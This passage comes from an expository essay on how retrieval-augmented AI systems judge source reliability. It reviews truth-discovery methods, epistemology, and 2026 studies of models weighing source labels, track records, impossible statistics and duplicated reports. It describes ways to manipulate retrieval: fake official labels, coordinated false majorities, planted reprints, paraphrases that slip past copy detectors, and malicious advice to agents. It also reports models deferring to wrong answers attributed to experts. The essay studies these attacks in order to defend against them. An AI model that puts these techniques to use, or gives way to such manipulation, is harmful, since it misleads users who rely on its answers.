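|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Up to seven of nine sources are right only 10% of the time | Most sources give the same false answers, or a trusted source turns hostile after scoring |
| Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon | Ten misleading documents carry accurate labels as AI-generated or users' posts | The attacker labels a false document as government or peer-reviewed work |
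| Li and Chen | False documents contradict true ones, and up to 40% of the ratings are wrong | The attacker organizes false ratings, or links a lie to trusted pages by agreeing with them on other points |

### The price of using only approved sources

An operator can avoid estimating reliability by searching only sources that someone has already approved, but the system may then answer fewer questions. In an Icelandic comparison of an expert-written archive with open web search, Einarsson and colleagues report that reviewers found the question answered in 91.5% of their evaluations of web-search answers, but in only 48.5% for the archive. Of 179 questions that they reviewed in both versions, the web version alone answered 82 and the archive version alone answered eight.

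The archive version usually reported when it lacked the material. When it did answer, reviewers considered 87% of its answers publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% for the web version. Factual accuracy was about the same. Reviewers flagged a source in 6% of archive answers. The web figure was higher, but the two aren't comparable because the review form let reviewers flag archive articles only for their age.

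The flags are also a reason to avoid simple blacklists. Reviewers objected to 27% of the citations to one broadcaster with a declared anti-EU position, which is a bad record, but a blacklist would also exclude the majority that drew no objection. A reasonable compromise is to search the approved collection first, go to the open web if the collection has no answer, and tell the user which one the answer came from.

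### Grading the source and the statement separately

Intelligence services have long graded a source's reliability separately from the credibility of what it reports. British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty code for this around the Second World War, and NATO countries still use it in various forms. Analysts grade the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if they cannot judge its reliability. They grade the statement from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if they cannot judge its truth. A report might be graded A5 if an agent with an excellent record passes on an improbable rumor, or E1 if other sources confirm a known liar's story.

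Combining the grades too early would hide the difference between those two reports and a mediocre report from a mediocre source. It can also count the same evidence twice, as when an analyst marks a source down because its latest statement is improbable, then doubts the statement because the source has a low grade. Truth discovery has a similar flaw, because each source's score depends partly on its answer to the question in dispute. A system can avoid this by scoring each source only on its answers to the other questions.

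The letter F, which marks a source whose reliability can't be judged, is also worth copying. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave unknown sources 0.35, less than they gave users' posts, which treats an unknown source as if it had a bad record. In practice, people find it hard to grade a source separately from its information. In a 1968 study of US Army reports, Baker, McKendry and Mace found that the letter for the source and the number for the information usually matched, as in B2.

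### Where track records fail

A new site has no record, so the system has to assume a starting reliability. If it assumes 0.8, as Dong and colleagues did by default, each new site has a weight of 1.39 on a yes-or-no question, and four of them together outweigh an established source of reliability 0.99. An attacker can register four domains cheaply. If new sites start at 0.5 instead, they have no influence until they have built a record, however honest they are. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that online communities face the same choice. Where people can easily change names, newcomers have to earn trust, and honest newcomers bear part of the harm from other people's cheating.

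Reliability also varies by topic. Suppose a lifestyle site is right about 95% of recipe questions and 40% of health questions, and 90% of its record is about recipes. Its overall reliability is 89.5%, so its health claims get a weight of 2.14 when they should get −0.41. Scoring each topic separately would fix this, but most sites have too few checkable claims on any one topic. Hwang and colleagues say their method is hard to apply to specialized subjects because there are few other sources to check against.

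A source can keep its good record after someone else takes control of it. Kate Knibbs reported in *Wired* in 2024 that an entrepreneur had acquired the domain of The Hairpin, a defunct women's website with a loyal following, and filled it with AI-generated articles. Control can change faster when an account is hijacked. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to announce explosions at the White House, and the US stock market briefly fell. The account was authentic and the agency's record was excellent, so checking either would not have exposed the false report.

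A score based on a long record also changes slowly. A site with 990 right answers out of 1,000 could publish 50 lies in a row and still score 94%. Giving recent answers more weight helps, as does resetting the score when a domain changes owner, but neither would have caught a news agency's single false post about a bombing at the White House. Grading the statement itself would have offered better protection, since a real bombing there would have produced other reports within minutes.

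The most serious weakness of majority-based scoring is that it rewards a coordinated majority. In the example of the ten recall questions, if one person runs both B and C, they can give the same answers on both and lie on four questions. Even if A is right every time, B and C outvote it on those four questions in the first round, so they each score 10 out of 10 and A scores 6. Further rounds give the same result, so the method ranks the only honest site last.

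Some answers therefore have to come from outside the vote. Dong and colleagues found that setting the starting scores from Freebase, a database of known facts, roughly halved their model's error, though part of that gain may come from also testing the model against Freebase. Goldman's eclipses serve the same purpose, because whether an eclipse occurs doesn't depend on how many websites report it. An attacker can respond by telling the truth on questions that someone is likely to check and lying only on the rest. This at least takes more work than registering domains, because the attacker has to run an accurate website for a while.

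### Testimonial injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes a different failure, *testimonial injustice*, in which prejudice about a speaker's identity leads a hearer to give them less credibility than they deserve. Her main example is Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a black man whose truthful evidence a white jury refuses to believe. She argues that such hearers miss a truth and also wrong the speaker in their capacity as someone who knows things.

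A table that scores sources by type can cause the same harm without anyone intending it. If users' posts get 0.40 and official sources get 0.90, people without access to institutions are trusted less, whatever they know. Patients may describe a drug's side effect on forums years before an official page mentions it. The ranking would bury their posts, and users who never see them would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

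The best reply is that a system should rank sources by their track records and use status only for sources that don't have one yet. A low score that reflects many errors isn't prejudice, and Fricker doesn't count an innocent misjudgment as testimonial injustice. Measuring accuracy can also correct for status, as it did when Dong and colleagues found obscure sites that were accurate. Fricker's remedy is for hearers to notice where prejudice has probably lowered their estimate of a speaker's credibility and raise it. An operator could do something similar by checking whether posts from patients, or from any other group, are right more often than their scores predict.

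The reply works only if the records are fair. When official sources determine which claims count as correct, the patients' reports count as errors until the officials change their minds, so the patients' scores fall because they were right early. The system should also consider what a person was in a position to know. Someone who posts that a kettle handle came off in their hand has no credentials and no track record, but they are better placed than the regulator to know whether it did.

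## Whether models use what they know about a source

A retrieval system can give a model good information about a website's reliability, but the information is useful only if it affects the answer. Several experiments from 2026 tested separately whether models recognize signs of a trustworthy source and whether those signs change their answers. Models often did much better on the first test.

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) uses its title as a term for the mental mechanisms that protect people against misinformation from others. Vigilance toward the source concerns whom to believe. A good source must be competent, which means having genuine information, and benevolent, which means intending to share it. Vigilance toward the content concerns what to believe, for instance whether a claim is consistent with itself and with what the hearer already knows.

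Sperber and his coauthors regard vigilance as compatible with trust and opposed only to blind trust. People walk calmly through a crowded street because they watch where others are going, usually without noticing it. Even three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before.

Hearers' vigilance may also keep speakers honest. Kourken Michaelian, who defended gullibility against Elizabeth Fricker, doubted this. Sperber (2013) replied in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* that hearers' vigilance largely explains speakers' honesty. If he is right, a search assistant that believes whatever it finds will encourage people to publish more falsehoods.

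### Invented sources and repeated text

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's nationality. They invented the people, the facts and the sources, so nothing the models had learned in training could settle the question. One table might come from the civil registry of a fictional town and the other from a social media user called @GrantedMortal7505. The model had to choose between answers A and B, and the researchers measured how far the source labels moved its probabilities:

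source preference = P(A, with source labels) − P(A, without source labels)

If a model gives A a probability of 50% without source labels and 60% when A is labeled as coming from the registry and B from the social media user, its preference for the registry is 10 percentage points. The researchers averaged this preference over 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts, showing each pair in both orders because models tend to favor a particular position.

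In tests of 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma-3 families, all 13 preferred a fact with a source to one without. Overall, government sources ranked first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

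A town registry is probably a better source on nationality than a stranger on social media. But these registries didn't exist, so the models were responding to a name that any forger could put on a page.

The ranking was also easy to overturn. When the researchers showed the social media user's table twice, all 13 models switched to preferring it to the government's, with an average shift of 30 points. Two copies from two different users produced a shift of 34 points. When both users' names appeared above a single copy, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government's version. The models therefore responded much more to a second copy than to a second person, although a second person who agrees may add some evidence and a second copy of one person's table adds none. This is worrying because a search can return three identical news pages.

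Schuster and colleagues then told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let simple repetition influence them. This weakened the effect but in most cases didn't restore the original ranking.

Training worked better. They trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B to minimize

0.2 × D(original without repetition, copy without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original without repetition, copy with repetition)

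where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The second term penalizes the copy for changing its answer when a table appears twice. Together with a prompt about credibility, the training reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, in conflicts between a government source and a table with no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. The training examples included only newspapers and individuals, so the improvement carried over to kinds of sources the copy hadn't practiced on.

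That result comes from one small model, and in this experiment a program could simply have deleted the duplicate table. It is unknown whether the training would help with real pages that reword each other. The main experiments also didn't let the models reason before answering and included no proprietary models.

Other evidence also shows that labels can outweigh content. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that preferences for particular sources sometimes completely override what the sources say, and that simple prompts often fail to correct this. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) describes a September test of four models that counted how often a model answered an exam question correctly by itself but switched to a wrong answer when the question attributed the wrong answer to someone. Attributing it to an expert had the strongest effect on every model,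 although anyone can claim to be an expert.

### Track records

In October 2026, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, published a test of whether models use a source's record of past accuracy. Two observers in an invented scenario disagree. One was right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. In separate requests, the researchers asked which observer had the better record and which report the model accepted. They then exchanged the two records and changed nothing else:

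swap effect = P(accept B, when B's observer has the better record) − P(accept B, when A's observer has it)

They tested 13 systems. The table shows seven that almost always identified the better record.

| Model | Identified the better record | Swap effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 |
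| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |

Zhang and colleagues set no correct answer for these choices because nothing in the scenario shows which observer is right. If we add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record, the estimated reliabilities are 8/10 and 5/10. If nothing else favors either report, the odds that the better observer is right are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. An answer key that always used the better observer's report would therefore be wrong about a fifth of the time. Measuring the change in choices avoids this problem.

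A sensible model that has to choose one report should always choose the better observer's, which gives a swap effect of 100 points. If it instead states a credence in B, that credence should move from 20% to 80%, or 60 points. GPT-6 Sol's result is therefore reasonable for a forced choice, but the same swing in a stated credence would be overconfident. Eight reports are also a short record, because a source that guesses on yes-or-no questions will get at least seven of eight right about 3.5% of the time, so a large collection of sources will include some lucky guessers.

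Models that neglected track records still used other information. GPT-5.4's choices moved by 70 points when the researchers changed whether the reports rested on independent evidence. When the scenario included a trusted record that settled the question, all seven models in the table were right at least 96% of the time. The models differed when they had to weigh uncertain evidence.

The researchers got two of three Qwen models to use the records more. Restating the relevant facts raised the swap effect from 1 point to 26 in Qwen3.5-27B and from 5 to 14 in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts by source made little further difference, but adding a rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to about 65 points in both models. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B stayed below 1 point throughout. A retrieval system could easily place each site's record beside its claim and include such a rule, though the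 researchers didn't test this on Claude or GPT models.

### Impossible statistics

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, June 2026) tested vigilance toward content in Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Qwen 32B, OLMo 3.1 Think and GPT-5.4. Each model read a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and then gave its own estimate. One source, an analyst, sometimes supported a figure with statistics that couldn't be right.

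In one version the analyst studied 2,400 customers and reported a retention rate of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. The usual margin of error for a sample of that size is

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 2,400) ≈ 1.7 percentage points

on each side, so the interval should be almost 60 times as wide. Other versions contained a correlation too high for such noisy data, or a p-value smaller than the experiment's design could produce.

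When the researchers showed the analyst's claim alone and asked for a statistical review, every model identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. Five of the six identified the correlation at least 75% of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so only 20% of the time. No model identified the p-value more than 23% of the time.

To measure the analyst's influence within the conversation, the researchers used

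influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

A score of 0 means the model followed the others, and 1 means it followed the analyst. In one case the others averaged about 82% and the analyst claimed 49%, with an interval only 0.06 points wide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said the interval was suspicious, but it then gave the analyst "significant weight" and estimated 52% to 55%, a score of 0.82 to 0.91.

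When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, a plausible description of the method increased the analyst's influence on the models, and valid statistics increased it further. Impossible statistics produced a further increase about 74% as large as the one from valid statistics. They should have produced none, and arguably should have reduced the analyst's influence, because someone who reports an impossible interval has made a mistake or invented it. Jargon from an unrelated method added very little, so the models were not responding to just any technical language.

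It isn't clear that the models noticed the problem and then ignored it. The five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the impossible interval in that reasoning in only 12% to 29% of cases, and often endorsed the analyst anyway. Pradhan and Goley also trained simple classifiers to tell valid statistics from impossible ones using the internal activity of Qwen 32B and OLMo. Classifiers trained on one subject and tested on another scored 0.87 and 0.88 when the claim was shown alone, but only 0.52 and 0.56 with the full conversation, where 0.5 is chance. The models may not check the numbers when their task is to combine sources. The track-record study leaves a similar doubt because it also tested recognition in a separate request.

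### Why warnings produce general skepticism

Pradhan and Goley next gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical checks to make. The analyst's influence score on Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.67 to 0.28 when the statistics were impossible, but also from 0.68 to 0.50 when they were valid. Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern. In the two smaller open models, the checklist increased the analyst's influence whether the statistics were impossible or valid.

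The researchers call this blanket skepticism, which seems slightly too strong because Opus became more skeptical of the impossible statistics than of the valid ones, and GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics but only 0.04 for valid ones. Still, even a checklist written by someone who knew the flaws in advance made models trust good evidence less.

The likely reason is that the checklist encourages doubt without making the model do the calculation. When the models reviewed claims in isolation, all six criticized every claim, including the valid ones. An objection that appears whether or not the statistics are sound has a likelihood ratio of 1. It would be safer to have a program calculate the margin of error and give the model the result.

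Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, use a measure that separates better judgment from greater stubbornness. In their October study, simulated users challenged both right and wrong answers from seven models: GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and three sizes of Ministral 3. If H is how often a model gives way when the user is right, and F is how often it gives way when the user is wrong, then

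d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose a model gives way to 90% of right users and 60% of wrong ones. After a warning, the figures are 60% and 22%. The model now resists far more bad challenges, but d′ is about 1.03 both times, so it is no better at telling the two kinds apart.

When a user cited a textbook that the model couldn't consult, five of the seven models became more likely to give way, and four became worse at distinguishing good corrections from bad ones. The researchers also told GPT-6 Luna, Llama and the smallest Ministral to revise their answers only on evidence. Only Llama, which had given way to almost every challenge before, became better at distinguishing good corrections from bad ones. These challenges came from users, but a web page can also cite a textbook that doesn't exist.

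The models did better when the system supplied a fact they could rely on. In a customer-service test, a system message stated whether the customer had passed an identity check. Five of the seven models never changed an unverified customer's account, though some of them readily abandoned correct answers elsewhere. This supports giving a model the results of authentication checks separately from the page's text.

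### Judging the website before reading the page

A system can also have the model score sources in a separate step, then let software act on the scores. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, March 2026) tested this with Qwen3 models of three sizes, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models first ranked web domains by authority, and their rankings were compared with PageRank, a link-based measure of importance. When Qwen3-32B scored lists of ten domain names, its rankings had a correlation of 0.74 with PageRank. Adding text from the websites lowered this to 0.63, perhaps because the writing distracted the model from the source. The text did help with pairs of sites that had similar PageRank.

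The researchers then collected ten web pages for each of 120 yes-or-no questions, mixing sites with high and low PageRank. The models answered only 51% to 58% of the questions correctly when they received all the pages. In another test, the model scored each page's address for authority without seeing the question or the text, and the system kept only the highest-scoring pages. Accuracy rose to between 63% and 77%, depending on the model and the number of pages kept. Selecting pages by relevance often led to lower accuracy than using all of them.

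This filter works even if a model ignores authority when it writes an answer, because the filter has already removed the low-scoring pages. But the test used few questions and a deliberate mixture of sites, which suited the method. PageRank is also a poor guide to truth, as Dong and colleagues found with gossip sites. The study doesn't show whether newer models need the filter as much.

### Advice to agents

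An *agent* is a model that takes a series of actions, such as following links or buying something, so misplaced trust can do damage before anyone reads an answer. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B in October. The agents had to find a safe download among websites that included real malware, choose the best deal among listings that included a scam, or select code that fixed a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, gave them advice that was either helpful or malicious.

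Without advice, the agents succeeded about 71% of the time. Malicious advice lowered this rate by about 41 percentage points, even though the agents could usually recognize it. When the researchers asked the agents to rate suggested actions from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), malicious suggestions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones averaged 0.54.

The researchers tried a warning that the advice might be manipulative. They also built a program that asks the model three separate questions: what action the advice recommends, how good that action is, and what the model would do without advice. The model doesn't see the advice when it answers the last two. The program keeps a trust score for the adviser, which starts at 0.5 and changes with each rating v. It follows the advice only if that score exceeds an estimate of the agent's own success rate. After the first suggestion, a favorable rating gives

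trust = 0.5 + 0.25v²

The average results, calculated from the changes the researchers report, were:

| Protection | Success with malicious advice | Success with helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Separate questions | 67% | 74% |

Robinson and colleagues present the program as keeping much of the benefit of good advice, but these figures suggest that it mostly ignores the adviser. With helpful advice, the agents did only about 3 points better than with none. This is partly because, under the formula, an agent with a success rate of 70% rejects a first suggestion unless its rating is above about 0.89, and two of the three tasks involved only one decision. Such caution is sensible when a bad suggestion could install a virus, but a search assistant with the same settings would rarely use anything from the pages it found. With only 24 tasks, the results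 for individual models are also uncertain.

### Human and machine bylines

A label can affect which documents a model cites as well as what it answers. In *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, Abolghasemi (2026) gave models ten documents for each question, only one of which contained the answer, and labeled each document as written by a human or a language model. With Llama 3 8B, 60% of citations pointed to the right document when it was labeled as human-written and the others as machine-written. With the labels swapped, the figure fell to 45%. For GPT-4 it fell from 66% to 60%, and Mistral 7B showed the same bias.

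He also found the bias when humans had written every document and when a model had rewritten every document, so differences in writing style can't explain it. The accuracy of the answers changed much less. All three models are old, and he didn't test whether current ones share the bias. If they do, someone who publishes machine-written pages could get more citations by adding a person's name to each one.

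## Tracing repeated reports to their origin

Three local news sites carry the same text about the kettle recall. Suppose each site is right about recalls 90% of the time. If each site investigated independently, the three reports would multiply the odds by 9 × 9 × 9, or 729, and raise a model's confidence from 50% to 99.9%. If two of the sites copied the first without checking, the three reports would raise it only to 90%. The sites are equally reliable in both cases, so a model also needs to know whether they would make the same mistakes.

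### When a second report adds evidence

Goldman works this out from Bayes' rule. Once a hearer has taken X's report into account, the likelihood ratio for Y's report of the same claim is

P(Y reports it, given that X did and it is true) ÷ P(Y reports it, given that X did and it is false)

Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They accept his claims whether true or false, so both probabilities are 1 and the ratio is 1. A thousand followers therefore add no evidence, although each is exactly as reliable as the guru. The same can be true of a source that repeats only some claims. If a newspaper reprints 40% of an agency's stories and chooses them by length, the ratio is 0.4/0.4, which is also 1. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector".

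When Y repeats a claim from X, Y's report adds evidence only if Y was more likely to repeat the claim if it was true than if it was false. This could be because Y investigated separately, or examined X's reasons and was prepared to reject them. Suppose a newspaper calls the manufacturer before reprinting a recall story, and the call would stop half of the false stories and none of the true ones. The newspaper is then twice as likely to reprint a true story as a false one, so its report raises a credence of 90% to about 95%. A fully independent report as reliable as the first would have raised it to 99%.

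The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice could treat experts as independent until there was evidence that they weren't. Goldman replied that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third party. Pollock's default would be even riskier on the web, where copying a page takes almost no effort.

David Coady (not C. A. J. Coady, who wrote *Testimony*) accepts in *When experts disagree* that judging a claim by how many people hold it is often a bad idea, but he says dependent opinions can sometimes add evidence. He argues that Goldman's proof to the contrary relies on an illegitimate assumption, and he thinks this matters for rumors. A rumor's spread could be evidence for it if people mostly pass on stories that fit what they know, because a story repeated many times would then have passed many small checks. Goldman's formula can accommodate this, because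 such people are more likely to repeat a true story than a false one. But people who share a post about a kettle probably don't check anything.

Jennifer Lackey also rejected the principle in a 2013 chapter, which Barnett tries to answer in *Belief Dependence*. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If he first checked her reasoning, or at least made sure she was good at logic, his answer seems to add some support to hers. If he copied blindly, it adds none, but Lackey attributes that to his irrationality, so she sees no need for a principle about dependence.

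Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, and one person judges it by head movements. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. If the millions say male and the one says female, the chicken is equally likely to be either. Barnett concludes that a second opinion adds nothing if someone who knew the first could have predicted it with certainty. When Chad has vetted Beth, his good opinion of her is the evidence, and it would count just as much if he fell ill and missed the exam.

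Barnett's test suits retrieval better because it covers more than copying. If a hundred shopping sites take their safety notices from the same product database, an error in the database will appear on all of them, even if they never copy one another.

### What partly dependent reports are worth

Many reports are neither copies nor fully independent. For numerical estimates, Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler published a formula in 1985. Suppose k sources estimate how many kettles have a loose handle. Their errors follow a normal distribution with the same variance, and the errors of any two sources have correlation ρ. The variance of the average estimate is then [1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k times that of a single estimate, so the k sources are worth

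k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, three sources are worth about 1.9, and no number of sources is worth more than 1/0.3, or 3.3.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, work out the corresponding values for yes-or-no reports. In their model a source has the right answer with probability a, and each report from that source reverses its answer with probability e. A single report is therefore right with probability

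r = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

They keep r at 65% and vary the dependence δ, which is the correlation between whether one report is right and whether another from the same source is. At δ = 0 the source is always right and every error arises separately in a report. At δ = 1 every error comes from the source, and the reports are plain copies. If three reports from one source agree, their joint likelihood ratio is

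[a(1 − e)³ + (1 − a)e³] ÷ [(1 − a)(1 − e)³ + ae³]

For δ = 0.3, a is 0.749 and e is 0.199, which gives a ratio of about 2.87. The table gives each report's value as an equivalent number of independent reports, and the credences start from even odds.

| Dependence δ | Second report adds | Third report adds | All three are worth | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 74% |
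| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 65% |

Even mild dependence removes most of the value of a third report. At δ = 0.3, unlimited reports could at most reveal the source's own answer, which is right 74.9% of the time. An answer backed by three agreeing reports is already right 74.1% of the time. An assistant that finds three garbled accounts of a recall notice would do better to look for the notice than for a fourth account. Once it has the notice, accounts based only on it add no further evidence.

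Reports can also lack independence because language models wrote them. Shao and colleagues cite evidence that large language models make highly correlated errors even when the models come from different companies. Three product pages, each written by a different model, may therefore provide little more evidence than one page.

### Telling a model to count each source once

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tested this on 2,976 artificial problems, each with two sources and three reports per source. The prompt gave the reliability of the reports, their dependence and which source each came from, so every problem had an exact answer. Their instruction was to use only the earliest report from each source.

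Each model's score is the squared difference between its stated probability and the exact one. The table shows how much the instruction reduced this error, so a negative number means the instruction increased it.

| Model | Reports err independently (δ = 0) | Reports are copies (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −0.044 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.044 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.030 | +0.030 |
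| GPT-6 Luna | +0.014 | +0.003 |

Opus and Sol got almost every problem right without help, but they followed the instruction perfectly and so discarded good evidence. Starting from even odds, if all six reports agree and their errors are independent, the correct credence is 97.6%, whereas counting one report per source gives 77.5%. An increase of 0.044 in squared error corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points.

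Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight without the instruction. When the reports were copies, it treated three as worth 2.9 independent ones, so there the instruction helped. Luna mostly stayed close to the starting odds whatever the reports said. It rarely followed the instruction exactly, but its answers moved somewhat in the right direction. (Its gain for copies is too small to distinguish from zero.)

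A gentler note said that copies add nothing but different original reports from one source may add something. It did almost no harm to any of the four models, although it helped Haiku with copies much less than the blunt instruction did. An operator should therefore test an instruction on its own model, using questions with known answers, before adopting it.

Retrieval is harder than these problems because web pages don't come labeled with their level of dependence. Opus and Sol matched the exact answer on every problem when they had exact figures for dependence. When the researchers described the level of dependence in words instead, Opus matched the exact answer on 32% of the problems and Sol on 44%. Neither model could be expected to match it every time without the figures, but a real system won't have them either.

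### How often agreeing pages share a source

In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant. All had passed an automatic check for correctness, but 33.2% cited several web addresses that traced back to the same original evidence. A user who saw three links beside such an answer would probably assume that three sources had independently confirmed it.

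News contains a lot of copying. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9% of a random sample of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and left out many articles' near-copies.

Their detector takes the first 2,000 characters of each article and lists every run of five consecutive words. The similarity of two articles is

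runs found in both ÷ different runs found in either

and the detector links two articles from different outlets if this is about 0.6 or more. To avoid comparing every pair in full, it turns each list into 64 numbers, chosen so that the share of matching numbers estimates the similarity. Unlike a hash of the whole file, this measure barely moves when an editor writes a new headline. An article of 300 words has 296 such runs, and replacing one word in the middle changes only five of them, which leaves a similarity of 0.97.

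Metales and colleagues used an AI assistant to help sort 150 of the linked pairs by why they matched. News agencies accounted for 52, shared ownership for 40, licensed material for 22, press releases for eight and republication by an aggregator for one. The other 27 were errors where the detector had matched text such as login pages and paywall notices. Removing lines that appeared in at least 20 articles eliminated nearly all of these errors and left the overall estimate at 18.9%.

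### Three reprints of a lie

Schuster and colleagues had already found that repetition can outweigh a model's preference for better sources. Metales and colleagues tested the effect with invented news reports. They made up 80 false claims about people who don't exist and asked four models, all much less capable than today's best, whether each claim was true. The table shows how often the models accepted the false claims.

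| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with a note that they share one source | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The copies carried the names of three different outlets. When all three carried the same outlet's name instead, Llama accepted none of the lies and phi4 accepted 62%, so the number of outlets named mattered as well as the repetition. A false note describing the copies as independent didn't significantly raise any model's acceptance.

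Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of zero is less impressive than it looks. Three reprints of one story should count as one report, and it accepted 64% of the lies after one report, so a model that counted them that way would have returned to about 64%. It also rejected every true claim about an invented person when the note was present. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story, so a mistaken note could make it reject real news.

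A retrieval system can avoid the problem by removing the copies before the model reads them. Metales and colleagues tried this by inserting claims into 15,084 real news articles, linking the copies into groups and showing the model only the earliest report from each group. The share of copied false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 57% to 9%, while its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama's acceptance of copied false claims fell about as much, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points, because repetition had made it more likely to accept those too. The result for copied false claims somewhat overstates how well the method works, since the researchers used the same text detector to find the copied articles and to link them into groups.

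Removing copies works better than requiring two separate groups before accepting a claim. The detector recognizes 92% of lightly edited reprints. If its misses are independent and someone plants ten reprints, the chance that at least one looks like a second source is

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%

and every further reprint raises it. A two-source rule also rejects true stories that only one outlet has reported.

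### Copies in different words

The detector matches runs of five words, so changing every fifth word defeats it. Metales and colleagues had phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each paraphrase 200 articles, and the detector linked none of the 600 paraphrases to its original.

Their alternative, the entity-novelty test, relies on the fact that a rewrite usually keeps the original's names and numbers, while a reporter who investigates tends to find new ones. Software extracts the names, dates, amounts and quotations from both reports and calculates

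novelty = items in the later report that are missing from the earlier one ÷ all items in the later report

A later report's novelty score is the share of its items that were not in the earlier report. If a second story contains ten items and eight of them were in the first, its novelty is 0.2. A score below 0.4 marks the later report as a copy. The typical phi4 rewrite scored 0.21, and the typical independent report of the same event scored 0.68. The test caught between 81% and 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. Adding this test reduced the share of reworded lies that phi4 accepted from 67% to 14%.

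But the test caught only 17% of the reports that journalists had based on the same source as an earlier one. A reporter who reworks a press release usually adds a few local names, which makes the story look independent, and a liar can do the same with made-up names. When the researchers told phi4 to add invented details to its rewrites, it accepted 34% of those lies even with the test in place. Lies from sources that coordinate without copying each other passed almost as often as before.

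The test can also discard the wrong page. It compares only names and numbers, not what a report says about them, so it can't distinguish "the manufacturer confirmed the recall" from "the manufacturer denied the recall." If a newsroom phoned the manufacturer and heard the same details, its report would be a real confirmation but would have a novelty score of zero. Using the score to lower a report's weight would be safer than deleting the report.

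Shared mistakes are often better evidence of copying than shared facts. Suppose two news sites each get a batch number wrong 5% of the time, and there are ten equally likely wrong numbers. If the sites work independently, they will print the same wrong number only once in 4,000 cases. If one copies the other, they will do so once in 20 cases, or 200 times as often. Printing the same correct number is only about 1.05 times as likely if one copied the other. Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava used this idea in 2009 to detect copying between databases. Metales and colleagues also recommend looking for shared errors, agency credits, common ownership and publication times.

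### Hearsay inside hearsay

Tracing a claim to its origin also shows how many people have handled it. If a news site repeats an agency report that quotes the manufacturer, the news page contains three layers of hearsay. Under *Rule 805* of the Federal Rules of Evidence (2012), a court may admit hearsay within hearsay only if "each part of the combined statements" falls under an exception. Tennessee Courts' *Rule 805*, the state version, gives the example of a hospital record in which a nurse has written down what a patient said. The exception for business records can cover the nurse's note, but the patient's words need their own exception, as did the bystanders' words in *Johnson v. Lutz*, which had none.

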